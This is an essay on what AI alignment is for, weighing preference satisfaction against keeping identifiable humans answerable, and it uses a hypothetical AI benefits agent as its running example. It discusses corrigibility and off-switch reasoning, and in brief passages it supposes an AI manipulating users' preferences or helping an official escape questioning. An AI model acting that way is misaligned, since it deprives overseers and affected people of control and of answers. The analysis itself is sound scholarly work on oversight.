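# What AI Alignment Is For: Satisfying Human Preferences or Keeping Humans Responsible

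## Two views of what alignment is for

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people want. In 1960, before the field existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) quote him in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* and describe a problem with two parts, which are that AI systems should fit human values and that they should stay open to human control.

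Satisfying people's preferences and keeping people in charge usually go together, and then it makes little difference which matters more. But a machine could do exactly what people want with nobody in charge of it, or do its job badly while people stay firmly in charge. How someone judges these cases depends on what they think alignment is for.

### A benefits office

Suppose a woman applies to a public benefits office for a disability allowance. The office refuses, and she appeals. Officers used to decide these appeals, but now an AI agent reads the file, requests missing documents, applies the rules and issues the decision without asking permission at each step. Independent judges who re-examine a sample of cases without time pressure find that the agent refuses fewer valid claims and pays fewer invalid ones than the officers did. The agent correctly rejects the woman's appeal. Does the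 office owe her anything more than a correct decision?

Claimants might lose the reasons for a decision when an AI system replaces officials, though real offices often give poor reasons. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025), which deals with California's food-assistance programme, points out that the explanations applicants receive rarely show the reasoning behind an automated decision, and can sound plausible while misstating the legal conditions. An AI system might give better explanations. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes an interface that would give a claimant the grounds of the decision, tell her what further evidence would help and walk her through an appeal. The article also warns that an official's written explanation can be a justification made up afterwards, and that courts have little means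 of seeing how the official really reasoned.

So if the applicant lacked only reasons, a good enough agent could give them to her, maybe better than the officers did. But there would still be no person who had the power to decide otherwise and is now responsible for the result. The two views disagree about whether she loses anything when there is no such person.

### The two theses

The preference-satisfying conception is the view that an AI system is aligned to the extent that its behaviour fits what people want, intend or would want on reflection. The accountability-preserving conception is the view that alignment should ensure that identifiable people keep the authority to decide and the duty to answer for what AI systems do.

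A preference ranks one outcome above another, so someone who could have only one of them would choose the one she prefers. Many AI researchers represent a person's preferences by assigning each outcome a number, which a machine can then try to make as large as possible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects this approach but states it precisely. A system that acts for one person, called its principal, is aligned if it satisfies that person's preferences as fully as possible. If it has many principals, it must do the same for their preferences in aggregate. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still calls this the dominant technical paradigm.

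The benefits office has many principals. The rejected applicant wanted the money, but the agent acts for the public, and we can suppose that most of the public wants the allowance to go to everyone who meets the conditions and nobody else. Her disappointment counts as one preference among many. On this view, the office succeeds to the extent that its decisions fit what its principals want.

An alignment target is whatever a system's behaviour should match, and preferences are only one possible target. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, also lists instructions, intentions, interests and values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises researchers for seldom explaining how values differ from preferences. The choice of target matters a good deal, but testing a system against any of these targets means comparing its behaviour with the target.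 The comparison covers who made the decisions only if that is part of the target.

On the accountability-preserving conception, somebody must always keep decision authority, meaning the recognised standing to settle what the office will do, including the power to refuse or reverse it. Mühlhoff's *What does “delegation” mean in LLM use* (2026), whose cases include a public administration terminating contracts, argues that people who use language models must keep their own judgment and the ability to justify the decision. Without these, he writes, delegation threatens to become "moral abdication". An opinion piece in Undark (2026) more bluntly calls for an actual human being, rather than "the system" or "the team", who can pause or disable the agent, and for a way to trace the agent's action back to whoever authorised it.

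Success on this view requires that the people who must answer for decisions also have authority over them. An office could appoint someone to handle complaints but give her no power over the decisions, or give her that power on paper but no time to use it. In one scenario that *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) put to survey respondents, staff approve most of the AI's welfare decisions without meaningful review, and an applicant reaches a human only after the AI has reviewed its own refusal. Despite its human staff, that office would count as a failure on the accountability-preserving conception, however good its decisions were.

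### Causing, answering, paying and blame

"Responsible" can describe several relations that are easy to confuse. Suppose the agent misreads a scanned medical report and refuses a valid appeal, and the applicant goes two months without money.

The agent's misreading caused the refusal, and the clerk who scanned the page crookedly was also a partial cause. But causing an outcome does not by itself make anyone morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. It is doubtful that he deserves blame.

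The answerable person is the one whom others can properly ask for reasons. In the office, this might be the head of appeals. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) separates answerability from blame by the replies such a person can give. She may justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it. If she cannot, she may excuse it by showing that the refusal was a mistake but that she could not reasonably have known the agent misread crooked scans. She is blameworthy only if neither reply holds up, for instance because three officers had warned her about the scans and she did nothing. She owed the applicant an answer in all of these cases. Not all philosophers use the word this way. David Shoemaker ties answerability to a person's own evaluative judgments, and on his account, as Baum and colleagues read it, someone whose judgment was flawless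 has nothing to answer for.

Accountability also requires an audience with some power over the actor. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. The actor has to explain and justify her conduct, the forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, since without it she is only volunteering information. He also distinguishes accountability from responsiveness to people's needs and preferences. Consulting people beforehand may make a policy more legitimate, but it leaves out the justification, the judgement and the consequences. He was writing about the European Union, but his distinction is very close to the one between aligning AI to satisfy human preferences and aligning it to keep humans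 responsible.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair the harm, and it can apply without moral blame. The office may have to pay the applicant her two months of arrears even if no one on staff did anything wrong. Compensation can also be paid without revealing much about who decided what. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which catalogues legal and political challenges to automated decisions, lists a $20 million outcome in a case against Michigan's unemployment agency over its MiDAS system. A payment like that compensates people but doesn't identify which official could have stopped the error.

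DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that present AI agents cannot themselves be the accountable party. Engineers can retrain an agent, restrict its tools or shut it down, but it has no career or professional standing to lose, so the prospect of consequences does not influence its choice as it would an officer's. The people around the agent bear the consequences. If none of them meets the conditions for being responsible either, then no one is responsible for the harm, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

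### Four versions of the office

A decision can be good or bad whether or not someone is answerable for it. In the table, an officer "who answers" also has the authority to change the result. To keep the comparison simple, we assume for now that the public cares about correct decisions and has no separate wish for a human to make them.

| Office | What happens there | On the preference-satisfying conception | On the accountability-preserving conception |
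|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with an officer who answers | The agent decides well. A named officer sets its instructions, can reverse any decision and answers to a tribunal. | Success | Success |
| Accurate, with nobody to ask | The agent decides equally well. Staff forward its letters, and none of them can explain or reverse a refusal. | Success | Failure |
| Error-prone, with an officer who answers | The agent often refuses valid claims. The named officer has to explain the refusals, can overturn them and may lose her post. | Failure | Success at keeping people in charge, who have then used their authority badly |
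| Error-prone, with nobody to ask | The agent often refuses valid claims, and applicants' letters go back to the agent. | Failure | Failure |

The two views agree on which office is best and which is worst. *Beyond Explanation* catalogues a 2012 Indiana case that looks rather like the worst. It records no access for the people who challenged the state's automated welfare system, and their administrative challenge failed.

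The two conceptions differ on the accurate office with nobody to ask. A defender of the preference-satisfying conception could reply that real people do want a human decider, so the supposition above is unfair. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of AI in the British public sector, provides some evidence that they do. One participant said their organisation did not think AI should make decisions affecting benefit payments or claims, and participants pressed for a specific human to be accountable. If the wider public feels the same, the office is failing to give people something they want, which is a fault under both conceptions.

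I don't expect this to end the dispute, because the wish then counts only as a preference. It has to be weighed against the wish for accurate decisions, and it stops counting if people no longer have it. The participant who objected to AI deciding on benefits, for example, qualified the objection with "at the moment". Someone who holds the accountability-preserving conception thinks the applicant should have a person to turn to even after most people have stopped caring about it.

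The error-prone office with an officer who answers is awkward for that conception, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor, and from 2013 to 2019 it wrongly demanded that families repay childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry followed, and key officials resigned. *Beyond Explanation* records that the government also resigned in 2021. A defender can say that something worked, since parliament had people to question and they lost office. But the wrongful demands had gone on for six years. For much of that time the families arguably faced the error-prone office with nobody to ask, and officials answered only after the harm was done.

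On the accountability-preserving view of alignment, an accurate office with nobody to ask has a defect that its accuracy does not remove. Someone who holds this view can still think that office is better, all things considered, than a less accurate one with somebody to ask. They may care more about avoiding wrongful refusals, since refusing a valid claim can leave a family without money for food.

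### The purpose and the means

What alignment is for is a separate question from how to achieve it. Gabriel divides the problem into a technical part, how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values or principles to build in. He also asks who has the right to choose them, so even someone who cares only about which values to build in faces a question about authority.

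One reason to distinguish purpose from means is that the same means can serve either purpose. An office might require an officer to approve every refusal because officers catch some of the agent's mistakes, or so that a person has really made the decision. The approval screen would look the same in both cases. But if the officers' corrections started to make the decisions worse, the first office would have a reason to drop the requirement and the second would not, or not yet.

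The technical problem is not fully separate from the choice of values. Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, suits moral theories on which we should maximise something, but it is less clear how to use it to make a system respect rights. A duty to answer for what a system does seems even harder to write as a reward, because it is a fact about the people around the system.

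This might suggest that accountability is separate from alignment, which is how DeBardeleben uses the terms. For him, alignment concerns whether a model will behave well, and accountability concerns what happens when it does not. He has a point that only the surrounding institution can supply accountability, but the system's design affects whether it can. Baum and colleagues ask that the person in charge be able to state the agent's instructions as reasons, check its record against them and revise them. If an agent allows none of this, the head of appeals has little to say to an applicant, whatever her job description requires. If designers should aim at systems that a person can answer for, it matters less whether we call that aim alignment.

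### Holding both views

Most people will want both accurate decisions and an answerable officer, and they can hold both conceptions at once. They might rank them, for example by insisting on an officer with real authority and then choosing the most accurate agent she can oversee. Someone with the opposite ranking would choose the most accurate arrangement available and add an answerable officer wherever that doesn't reduce accuracy.

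Or one aim may be a means to the other. An officer who expects questions from a tribunal has a reason to look for errors, and complaints that reach a person with authority can lead to corrections. *Fault Lines* reports a near miss in which a social worker asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and the summary was completely different from the assessment. The client might have got the wrong care plan if the social worker had not read it. A system that fits its principal's intentions also makes responsibility possible, because an officer can hardly answer for an agent that ignores what she intended.

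The near miss is a good reason to have a human reader while the machine makes mistakes that the reader can catch. It is a much weaker reason to keep an officer in the imagined office, where the agent is already more accurate than she is. Anyone who wanted the officer only as a safeguard against error should be willing to let her go once she adds more errors than she removes. Someone who would still keep her, even though this means more wrong decisions, values her authority and accountability for their own sake, and needs to say how many more wrong decisions they would accept to preserve them.

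## Alignment as satisfying human preferences

What people ask for can differ from what they would want if they knew more. Versions of the preference-satisfying conception differ in how far they let an AI system depart from the request. The best-known training method starts from people's choices between pairs of answers. Other versions have the system infer a hidden goal, try to do what its principal wants, or act on what humanity would want after much more learning and reflection. Each version also gives people a different job. If their only job is to supply information about what they want, their authority to decide is useful only while the system is learning. That would explain why the benefits office that makes accurate decisions but has nobody to ask counts as a success.

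### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a language model that can already write. The developer pays people, called raters, to look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that predicts the raters' picks. The usual formula linking scores to picks comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

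$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The formula is the two-option case of a model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality. The model assumes that people mostly choose what they value more but sometimes make random mistakes, especially when the options are close in value.

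Suppose 100 raters compare two refusal letters for the benefits office. Letter A gives the reasons for the refusal, while letter B only announces it, and 80 raters pick A. If the developer fixes *r*(B) at 0, then *r*(A) has to be about 1.39, because *e* to the power 1.39 is about 4, and 4/(4 + 1) is 80%.

The developer next adjusts the language model so that it earns high scores while staying close to the original model:

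$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers *y* that the new model, π, writes. The second term penalizes drift from the original model, π₀. Drift is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the new model's answers, so it is zero when the two models behave identically, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, training tends to produce strange answers that score highly but read badly, because the reward model was trained only on judgments of ordinary ones.

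Say the original model writes letter A 20% of the time and letter B 80% of the time, and β is 1. Leaving the model alone gives a total of 0.28. Always writing A gives an average score of 1.39, but subtracting the drift penalty of 1.61 brings the total to −0.22. The best policy writes A half the time, for a total of 0.47. If the developer lowers β to 0.5, the best share of A rises to 80%, and as β approaches zero the share approaches 100%. So the 20 raters who liked the short letter may keep some influence or lose all of it, depending on the β that the developer picks.

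The developer also chooses the prompts, the raters and the instructions they follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge how well an answer meets a criterion such as helpfulness or harmlessness, so a rater may pick the answer she likes less. It is often unclear whom the raters are supposed to represent. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 alignment papers and found that 91% did not refer to any specific group whose values the system should follow. It quotes one exception, in which the researchers wrote that their method aligned GPT-3 with "a specific group of people", mostly their own labelers and researchers.

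Developers no longer rely on human comparisons alone. Direct preference optimisation keeps the comparisons but skips the separate reward model. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles and is then trained on the revisions. Language models also rate answers in place of people, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* cites papers that justify this by calling people unreliable, expensive or slow. Developers also train models on tasks that software can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests, so nobody has to compare answers.

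The ease of these substitutions suggests that raters were there to provide information, which a developer can get from a cheaper source of labels. A judge also has the authority to make rulings, which a model does not gain by predicting them.

### Assistance games

Raters usually finish their work before anyone uses the model. In an assistance game, by contrast, a person and a machine work on a task together while the machine is still learning what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the version that much later work builds on. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, has made this approach central to his proposals for safe AI.

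Earlier methods had a machine infer a person's goals by watching her. A robot that adopted those goals as its own might want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is also a poor teacher, because she never stops to show the robot where the spare supplies are.

An assistance game has two players, a human (H) and a robot (R). At each step both see the state of the world, *s*, and each chooses an action, *a*. Both then receive the same reward:

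$$r_t = R(s_t, a^{\mathrm{H}}_t, a^{\mathrm{R}}_t; \theta)$$

The hidden objective, θ, determines the reward for each combination of state and actions. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot knows only how likely each possible θ is. Because both receive the same reward, the robot has a reason to watch the human and ask her questions, and she has a reason to teach it.

One of their examples involves a human and a robot making paperclips and staples. To the human, a paperclip is worth θ, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items. The robot, which starts with no idea of θ, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she makes what she likes best, her two paperclips are worth 1.04, but the robot concludes that she probably likes paperclips a good deal and makes 90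 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, her own work is worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of her own work by 0.04 and raises the value of the robot's work by 3.2.

The human's action is therefore partly a signal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models it as one, with the human as sender and the robot as receiver. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the pair can play as well as possible even if the robot considers only the present state of the world and its belief about θ. An instruction that the human gave yesterday then matters today only if it changed either of these. Uncertainty about θ can even give the robot a reason to let the human switch it off, as in the off-switch game, but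 only because her decision is evidence about θ. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell likewise calls human behaviour the "ultimate source of information" about the preferences that a machine should satisfy.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to language-model agents that have to decide when to ask the user a question. Suppose a wrong guess about what an officer wants does 100 units of harm and interrupting her does 10. If an agent is 80% sure of its guess, the expected harm of not asking is 20, so it asks. If it is 95% sure, the expected harm is only 5, so it acts without asking. As the agent learns the office's standards, it will consult the officers less, and eventually it may have no reason to consult them.

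That point may be a long way off. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled assistance games to about 10^400 possible goals, where a few earlier studies had used around ten or fewer, and real offices are more complicated still. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives learning methods that, over many rounds, achieve roughly 63% of the best joint strategy's reward, and proves that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable. A person who can correct the assistant should therefore stay useful for some time, but her usefulness lies in what her corrections reveal about human preferences.

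The shared reward in an assistance game depends on who does what as well as on the result, so θ can include a person's wish to settle some matters personally. If the head of appeals wants to decide the hard cases herself, a robot that decides them correctly for her may earn less reward than one that leaves them to her. The definition therefore allows for more than researchers usually use it for, which *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) fairly describes as primarily formalising uncertainty about human objectives and the informational value of human behaviour.

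### Trying to do what someone wants

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop learning from human comparisons, uses a narrower definition. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls a system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants it to do. A system that buys apples because it thinks she likes them is aligned even if she prefers oranges. So is a benefits agent that misreads a scanned report while trying to apply the office's rules. This definition, often called intent alignment, concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an intent-aligned system may still satisfy people's preferences badly. Christiano also concedes that it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system, and that "what H wants", where H is the person, is even more problematic.

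Doing what someone wants done is different from achieving her goals. The Alignment Forum question *What term do people use for the definition of alignment* gives the example of an employer who wants her parents looked after but doesn't intend her employee to do it. If the employee turned up at the parents' house to help, he would be serving one of her goals without her permission. On Christiano's definition, then, the person has a modest kind of authority, because she sets the task as well as revealing a goal.

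His earlier post *Corrigibility* (2017) goes further and is hard to reconcile with the idea that people matter only as sources of information. He calls an agent corrigible, in a broad sense, if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and keep effective control of their resources. He considers an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference that it be corrigible. When she presses the off button, the agent stops because she wants it to, without needing to treat the press as new evidence about her other goals.

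Christiano thinks this is safer than an agent that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with her. If an assistance-game robot's estimate of her values differs slightly from what she would conclude on reflection, she and the robot may become adversaries. But an agent needs only a rough model of her to predict that she doesn't want it to lie to her or ignore the off button.

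This gives the overseer authority even when she has nothing left to teach the agent, but only while she wants that authority. Christiano claims that such an agent will be "robustly corrigible if we want it to be", so if the overseer would rather not be bothered, the agent won't bother her.

### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) departs furthest from what people say they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision, but Yudkowsky doesn't think it would help him, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls this better-informed wish Fred's volition.

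His proposal for a superintelligent AI extends the idea to everyone. The AI should start from humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish to be, and had grown up farther together. It should act where these wishes agree and it can predict them. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Fred's wish for box B is a short distance away, but at a long distance he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

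The AI would work all this out from knowledge about people, which might include a complete readout of their brains. A person's actual decisions are only the starting point. Yudkowsky doesn't recommend that people treat one another this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky writes, "that settles it", because humans extrapolate unreliably and are too inclined to interfere with others for their own good. He thinks a powerful AI calls for different precautions. Even so, in his later wiki entry on the proposal, he offers it only to someone who is extremely confident that they can align an advanced AI on complicated targets.

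Two features of the proposal give people a larger role than supplying data. First, the AI should leave options open and wait when the future depends on choices that humanity hasn't yet made and the AI can't predict. In such cases people have no settled wish for the AI to discover, and have to create one by deciding. Second, Yudkowsky wants the AI to replace itself or shut down if the extrapolated volition is against the whole arrangement. In a mailing-list message from June 2004, he described the collective volition as the same function that makes the decisions about the AI's code, rather than something external that the AI tries to satisfy.

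On that description, the humanity that remains in charge is an extrapolated one. Suppose the agent at the benefits office correctly predicts that the head of appeals would grant a certain appeal after a month of study, and grants it in her name. A tribunal then asks her why. She hasn't done the study, and if her extrapolated judgment is far from her current one, she may not be able to follow the reasoning. She can't answer for the decision, even though she would have endorsed it.

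### The case against preferentism

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much alignment research rests on four "preferentist" theses, and they reject all four. This outlook does seem common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* found that 82% of the 94 papers it reviewed used preferences as a stand-in for values and that 87% used some form of utility maximisation. But it selected them from papers citing four well-known works, most of which are about training models on human feedback, so it was likely to find a lot of preference learning.

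According to the first thesis, people act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people make systematic mistakes, for instance when the framing of a choice changes what they choose. They also argue that people cannot always rank their options. Someone might be unable to rank staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty against moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Their third objection is that people build their preferences out of values and reasons, which a ranking leaves out. A defender of the preference-satisfying conception can accept most of this and still correct for known mistakes, give more weight to choices made after long thought, and use people's reasons as evidence of what they would prefer in new situations.

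The second thesis is that rational agents maximise expected utility and that AI systems should do so too. One argument for it is that others can exploit anyone who doesn't. Suppose a woman cannot rank a job in Oslo against a job in Rome. She might swap the Oslo job for the Rome job, then swap back to the Oslo job at lower pay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following work by Thornley, reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. They add that expected utility theory gives no guidance about which basic preferences are acceptable.

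The preference-satisfying conception does not require this thesis. A system could leave the gaps in someone's preferences unfilled and let her choose. She would then have the last word, because there is no preference to satisfy until she decides. It is harder to say what the system should do about unacceptable preferences. More information would change some people's cruel wishes, but probably not everyone's.

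The third thesis is that a system with one principal should satisfy her preferences. These vary between contexts and change over her life, so the thesis has to specify which ones count. One answer is the preferences she would have if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a partial solution, since it handles changes that come from learning. But preferences also change when people drift, deliberately take up new ways of life, or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and in those cases neither the earlier nor the later preferences need be better informed.

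An AI system may itself change people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that whether a system satisfies expressed preferences does not show whether it respects people's agency or gets compliance by shaping their wants. A defender can answer that people also have preferences about how their preferences change, and would object to manipulation if they knew about it. This seems right for most people today, but thorough enough manipulation could change those preferences too, so that people would no longer object.

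The last thesis, that a system with many principals should satisfy their aggregate preferences, gets its theoretical support from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person and the AI maximise expected utility, that everyone shares the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the AI's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

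$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that one can compare utilities across people in the way that aggregating preferences requires. They also warn that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model trained on their pooled judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They think that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial planner for all humanity has an incentive to do so, and that such a planner would concentrate immense power. They propose that AI systems follow norms that suit the systems' roles and that the people concerned negotiate.

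The best reply is that people can have preferences about procedures as well as outcomes. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. A simple count of their answers favours building it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto, and allow that everyone might prefer this rule once they properly understood its drawbacks and benefits. Someone who counts informed preferences about rules can therefore protect a minority while still aiming to satisfy preferences.

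### Preferring to decide

If preferences can be about rules, they can be about who decides. Someone may want, for its own sake, to choose her own career even if an AI system would choose better. So authority can have more than instrumental value on the preference-satisfying conception. An agent that perfectly predicts her choice and carries it out for her has not satisfied her preference, because she wanted to do the choosing.

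Applicants' wish for a named officer who can overturn the benefits agent's decisions counts in the same way. If that wish is strong enough, the preference-satisfying conception, like the accountability-preserving one, will support appointing such an officer.

Whether the preference for keeping the officer is strong enough depends on how much everyone else loses by employing her. Suppose the office serves 1,000 people, of whom 50 have appeals, and each of the 50 values the officer at 6 units. If each of the other 950 people loses 0.4 units by employing her, then with equal weights the total gain is 300 and the total loss is 380, so the office should let her go. If each loses 0.3 units, the total loss is 285 and the office should keep her. The appeals and whatever the office owes the people it refuses are the same in both cases.

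A defender could give applicants a veto, as with the copyright holders, but she then needs a reason for giving it to them and not to taxpayers. If her reason is that the office owes an answer to anyone it refuses, she is relying on the other conception. A better reason is that anyone can become disabled, so nearly everyone might on reflection want a guaranteed officer in case they need one. This could protect the officer for as long as people want the guarantee. People might also want it to last even if they later stop caring about it. But if the public does stop caring, the office has to choose between what people wanted before and what they want now, and an instruction to satisfy preferences doesn't settle which.

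Christiano's agent lets its overseer correct it because she wants to be able to. But answering to a tribunal is a burden, and the head of appeals might be happy to let the agent decide everything if it meant that nobody questioned her. If she is the agent's principal, an agent that serves her preferences has a reason to help her arrange this. If the public is the principal, her preference still counts toward the total. On the accountability-preserving conception, her preference doesn't release her from having to answer for decisions, because she owes that answer to the applicant and has no right to waive the obligation.

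## Norms, fair treatment and human agency as other targets

Many critics of the preference-satisfying conception still think of alignment as matching a system's behaviour to a target, but they want a better target than preferences, such as the norms of a social role, fair principles, human flourishing or people's capacity to run their own lives. Some of these targets would stop the benefits agent from doing things a majority might want. But even with a better target, there may still be no person who could have decided the rejected applicant's case differently and who has to answer to the applicant for the refusal.

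### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose negotiated, role-based norms that would differ from system to system. A system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would.

The benefits agent has roughly the role of an adjudicator, who should apply the published rules, consider the claimant's evidence and ignore the claimant's popularity. If most of the public dislikes a group of claimants, an agent that serves aggregate preferences has some reason to refuse them, while an agent that follows the norms of adjudication has no such reason.

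Negotiating the standards gives people authority over them, but not necessarily over particular decisions, since the agent could apply the agreed standards to every appeal without an officer. The negotiators could require the agent to work under an officer who answers for it. But if they decided that an officer costs too much, the agent would be aligned without one.

It also matters whether the people affected take part. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between working out a justification alone and arguing it with the people affected, who can contest it. One recent proposal is a compromise in which an AI system predicts affected people's counterarguments and takes account of them in advance. According to the same paper, language models don't yet simulate people well enough to do this on contested ethical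 questions. Even if they did, a simulated applicant could not reject the office's answer and take it to a tribunal.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare letting the people affected choose the norms with leaving the choice to experts in ethics. Nobody can be sure which moral views are correct, so experts can't justify their choice just by claiming to know. A democratic process offers a political justification instead, but it may not prevent people from using AI alignment to coerce others illegitimately. They lean towards combining expert judgment with public participation, alongside institutions that stop anyone from monopolising AI. Such institutions could make someone answerable for the rules, but that is different from answering for a decision made under them. For example, a minister can defend the conditions for a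 disability allowance without knowing why an AI agent misread a scanned medical report.

### Fair treatment of claims

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that two popular targets, human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance to a system that works in many settings and affects many parties. They also think that both targets neglect the need to justify a system to the people it affects, who disagree about what is valuable. They propose that AI systems follow principles produced by a fair process.

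*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes alignment as a four-way relationship between the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An aligned assistant satisfies the moral claims of the relevant parties and does not disproportionately favour any of them. A claim is more than a strong preference. An applicant who meets the conditions has a claim to the allowance, but a taxpayer who wants to pay less has no claim to have the office refuse her. On this account, an assistant that manipulates its user for the developer's benefit is misaligned, even if it does exactly what the developer intended.

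One candidate for a fair process is the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment by the political philosopher John Rawls. People choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will have in it, so they can't tilt the principles in their own favour. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* discusses Gabriel's proposal to choose principles for AI this way. The public can evaluate a principle more easily than a huge dataset of choices in particular cases. Someone who didn't know whether she would be an applicant, an officer or a taxpayer might well choose a principle that guarantees that a human decides each application. Or she might choose the most accurate agent available and spend the officer's salary on larger allowances.

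Of the accounts that only change the target, this one comes closest to the accountability-preserving conception, because the applicant is among the people to whom the system must be justifiable. But a good justification doesn't require a person whose job is to give it. The benefits agent could give the applicant good reasons even if no officer were answerable for its decisions. Gabriel and Keeling could reply that a fair process would probably require a public office to appoint an answerable officer. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction about what the process would produce.

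Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers become fiduciaries when people use their assistants over long periods. A fiduciary is a person, such as a trustee, who has discretion over someone else's important interests and must act for that person's benefit. Lange's reasons are that the developer controls the assistant's behaviour and memory and can change them at any time, the user cannot check those choices, and the assistant is designed in a way that encourages her to rely on it. The developer then owes her loyalty, care, good faith and candour. It can breach these duties without harming her, for example by training the assistant to keep her engaged when this conflicts with her interests. If one company trains the assistant and another runs it, each owes the duties that go with what it controls.

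Lange's account gives users of AI companions or tutors someone to hold responsible. It doesn't obviously help the benefits applicant, because she hasn't built up a relationship with the agent over months, and the office is its user. A defender of the account would have to find some other basis for what the office owes her.

### Aspirations and flourishing

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that fair procedures can have bad results if the people taking part have bad values. Where people treat bribery as normal, for example, they might agree to an assistant that helps them arrange bribes. Kazeev and Phan would instead train every AI system to meet a fixed minimum standard. The system's objective would be competence, meaning that it actually solves the user's problem, but it must stay factually accurate, honest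 and lawful. People could adapt the system to their own values as long as it still met this standard.

Kazeev and Phan argue that the floor represents what people aspire to on reflection rather than what they reward in the moment. Users say they want honesty but tend to rate an assistant higher when it agrees with them. Training a system on results, on the other hand, may teach it to tell beneficial lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that a patient sticks to it. They therefore treat honesty as a limit that good results cannot outweigh. Under this rule, a benefits agent could not falsely tell an applicant that her appeal was hopeless, even to spare her months of stress.

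Kazeev and Phan's floor protects some existing accountability. A lawful agent would have to respect an applicant's legal right to a human review, and it could not help officials evade legitimate adjudication. If the legislature repealed that right, though, an agent with no human above it could still satisfy the floor. Kazeev and Phan ask the alignment community to commit to the floor, and an applicant might reasonably wonder how she could hold that community to account for that decision.

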